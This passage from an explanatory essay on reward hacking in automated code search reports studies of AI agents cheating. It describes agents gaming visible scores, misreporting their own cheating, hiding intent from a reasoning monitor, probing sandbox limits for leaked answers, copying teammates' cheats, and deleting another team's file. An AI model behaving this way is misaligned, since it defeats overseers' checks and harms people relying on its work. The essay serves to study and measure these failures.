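The programs also differ. A judge can read a complete contest solution and compare it with a short problem statement, but a database of 30,000 lines may contain no suspicious line, because the fault is that its parts don't share information. Running a combined query exposes this much more easily than reading the code. Zhao and colleagues did not test a language-model judge on these programs, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods on large jobs.

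In a code search, hidden tests are best at finding work that is incomplete or fits only the visible tests. A reviewer who knows what the program is meant to do can more easily catch one that exploits a badly chosen score, such as the dust-tipping robot's. The reviewer might also notice the Cleanup policies that altered the game's state. The edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers would be harder to recognise, because it looked like tidying.

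If hidden tests decide which programs may become parents, they no longer count as held-out, and the final result needs a fresh set.

### Asking the optimiser about its own edits

Letting the optimiser check its own work would take fewer resources. In an earlier study, printed as an appendix to SpecBench, the same team periodically showed agents the history of their search and asked whether they were exploiting the benchmark. Their answers went into later prompts but could not block a program.

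There were 43 tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors and 10 optimisation problems such as packing and scheduling. A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not a more realistic hidden one. The best version of self-review, triggered by each new best score, cut the rate of reward hacking on graphics code from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on the optimisation problems from 44.1% to 64.8%. Triggering reviews at random with a 15% probability per step also helped on graphics code, but 10% and 20% did not. There is no clear reason why 15% should be special, so chance may account for part of the effect.

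Models' own accounts of their cheating are also unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempted cheating when asked, and called it wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Written reasoning can also mislead. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward included a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

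### The choice of model

How much cheating a reviewer has to catch depends heavily on which model writes the edits. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models 20 hard repair tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task and Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The real fixes were public online, but Gui blocked the network and removed later versions of the code from the machine, so the experiment measured attempts to find the answer, none of which could succeed.

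Gui sorted the attempts by how far they went beyond ordinary engineering. The mildest involved looking for later versions in the project's history. More serious ones involved searching the version-control system's internal storage, and the most serious involved searching the rest of the machine or probing the sandbox's limits. Gui did not count ordinary browsing of the history or remembering a fix from training.

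The two MiniMax models made such attempts in nine of the last ten tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code made one in just one of those ten, and Claude Opus 4.8 made its only attempt in the study in the same task. That task was to repair a build system, and Gui considers it reasonable to inspect installed software when doing so. More models tended to make attempts on harder tasks.

Gui sensibly declines to rank the models, because the categories are broad. Listing the installed libraries, for example, counts as the most serious kind of attempt, although an honest engineer might do it too. The study left out OpenAI's GPT models, which were incompatible with its harness. Gui thinks the models learned the habit from training environments that leaked answers. The traces are consistent with this, but the study did not vary how any model was trained. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety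 institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's similar conclusion that training techniques substantially shape cheating, along with capability.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan measured more recent models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

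Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates also depend on the test. AISI's cybersecurity tests of an earlier set of models produced a much narrower range. The figures reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* run from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, while GPT-5.6 Luna copied such cheats about 95% of the time.

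None of these figures measures how likely a particular edit in a code search is to be a cheat. If that chance were 0.8%, a search with 100 independent edits would have a 55% chance of producing at least one cheat. If it were 62.8%, the search would produce about 63, and the reviewer would have to catch nearly all of them to keep cheating programs from becoming parents for later edits.
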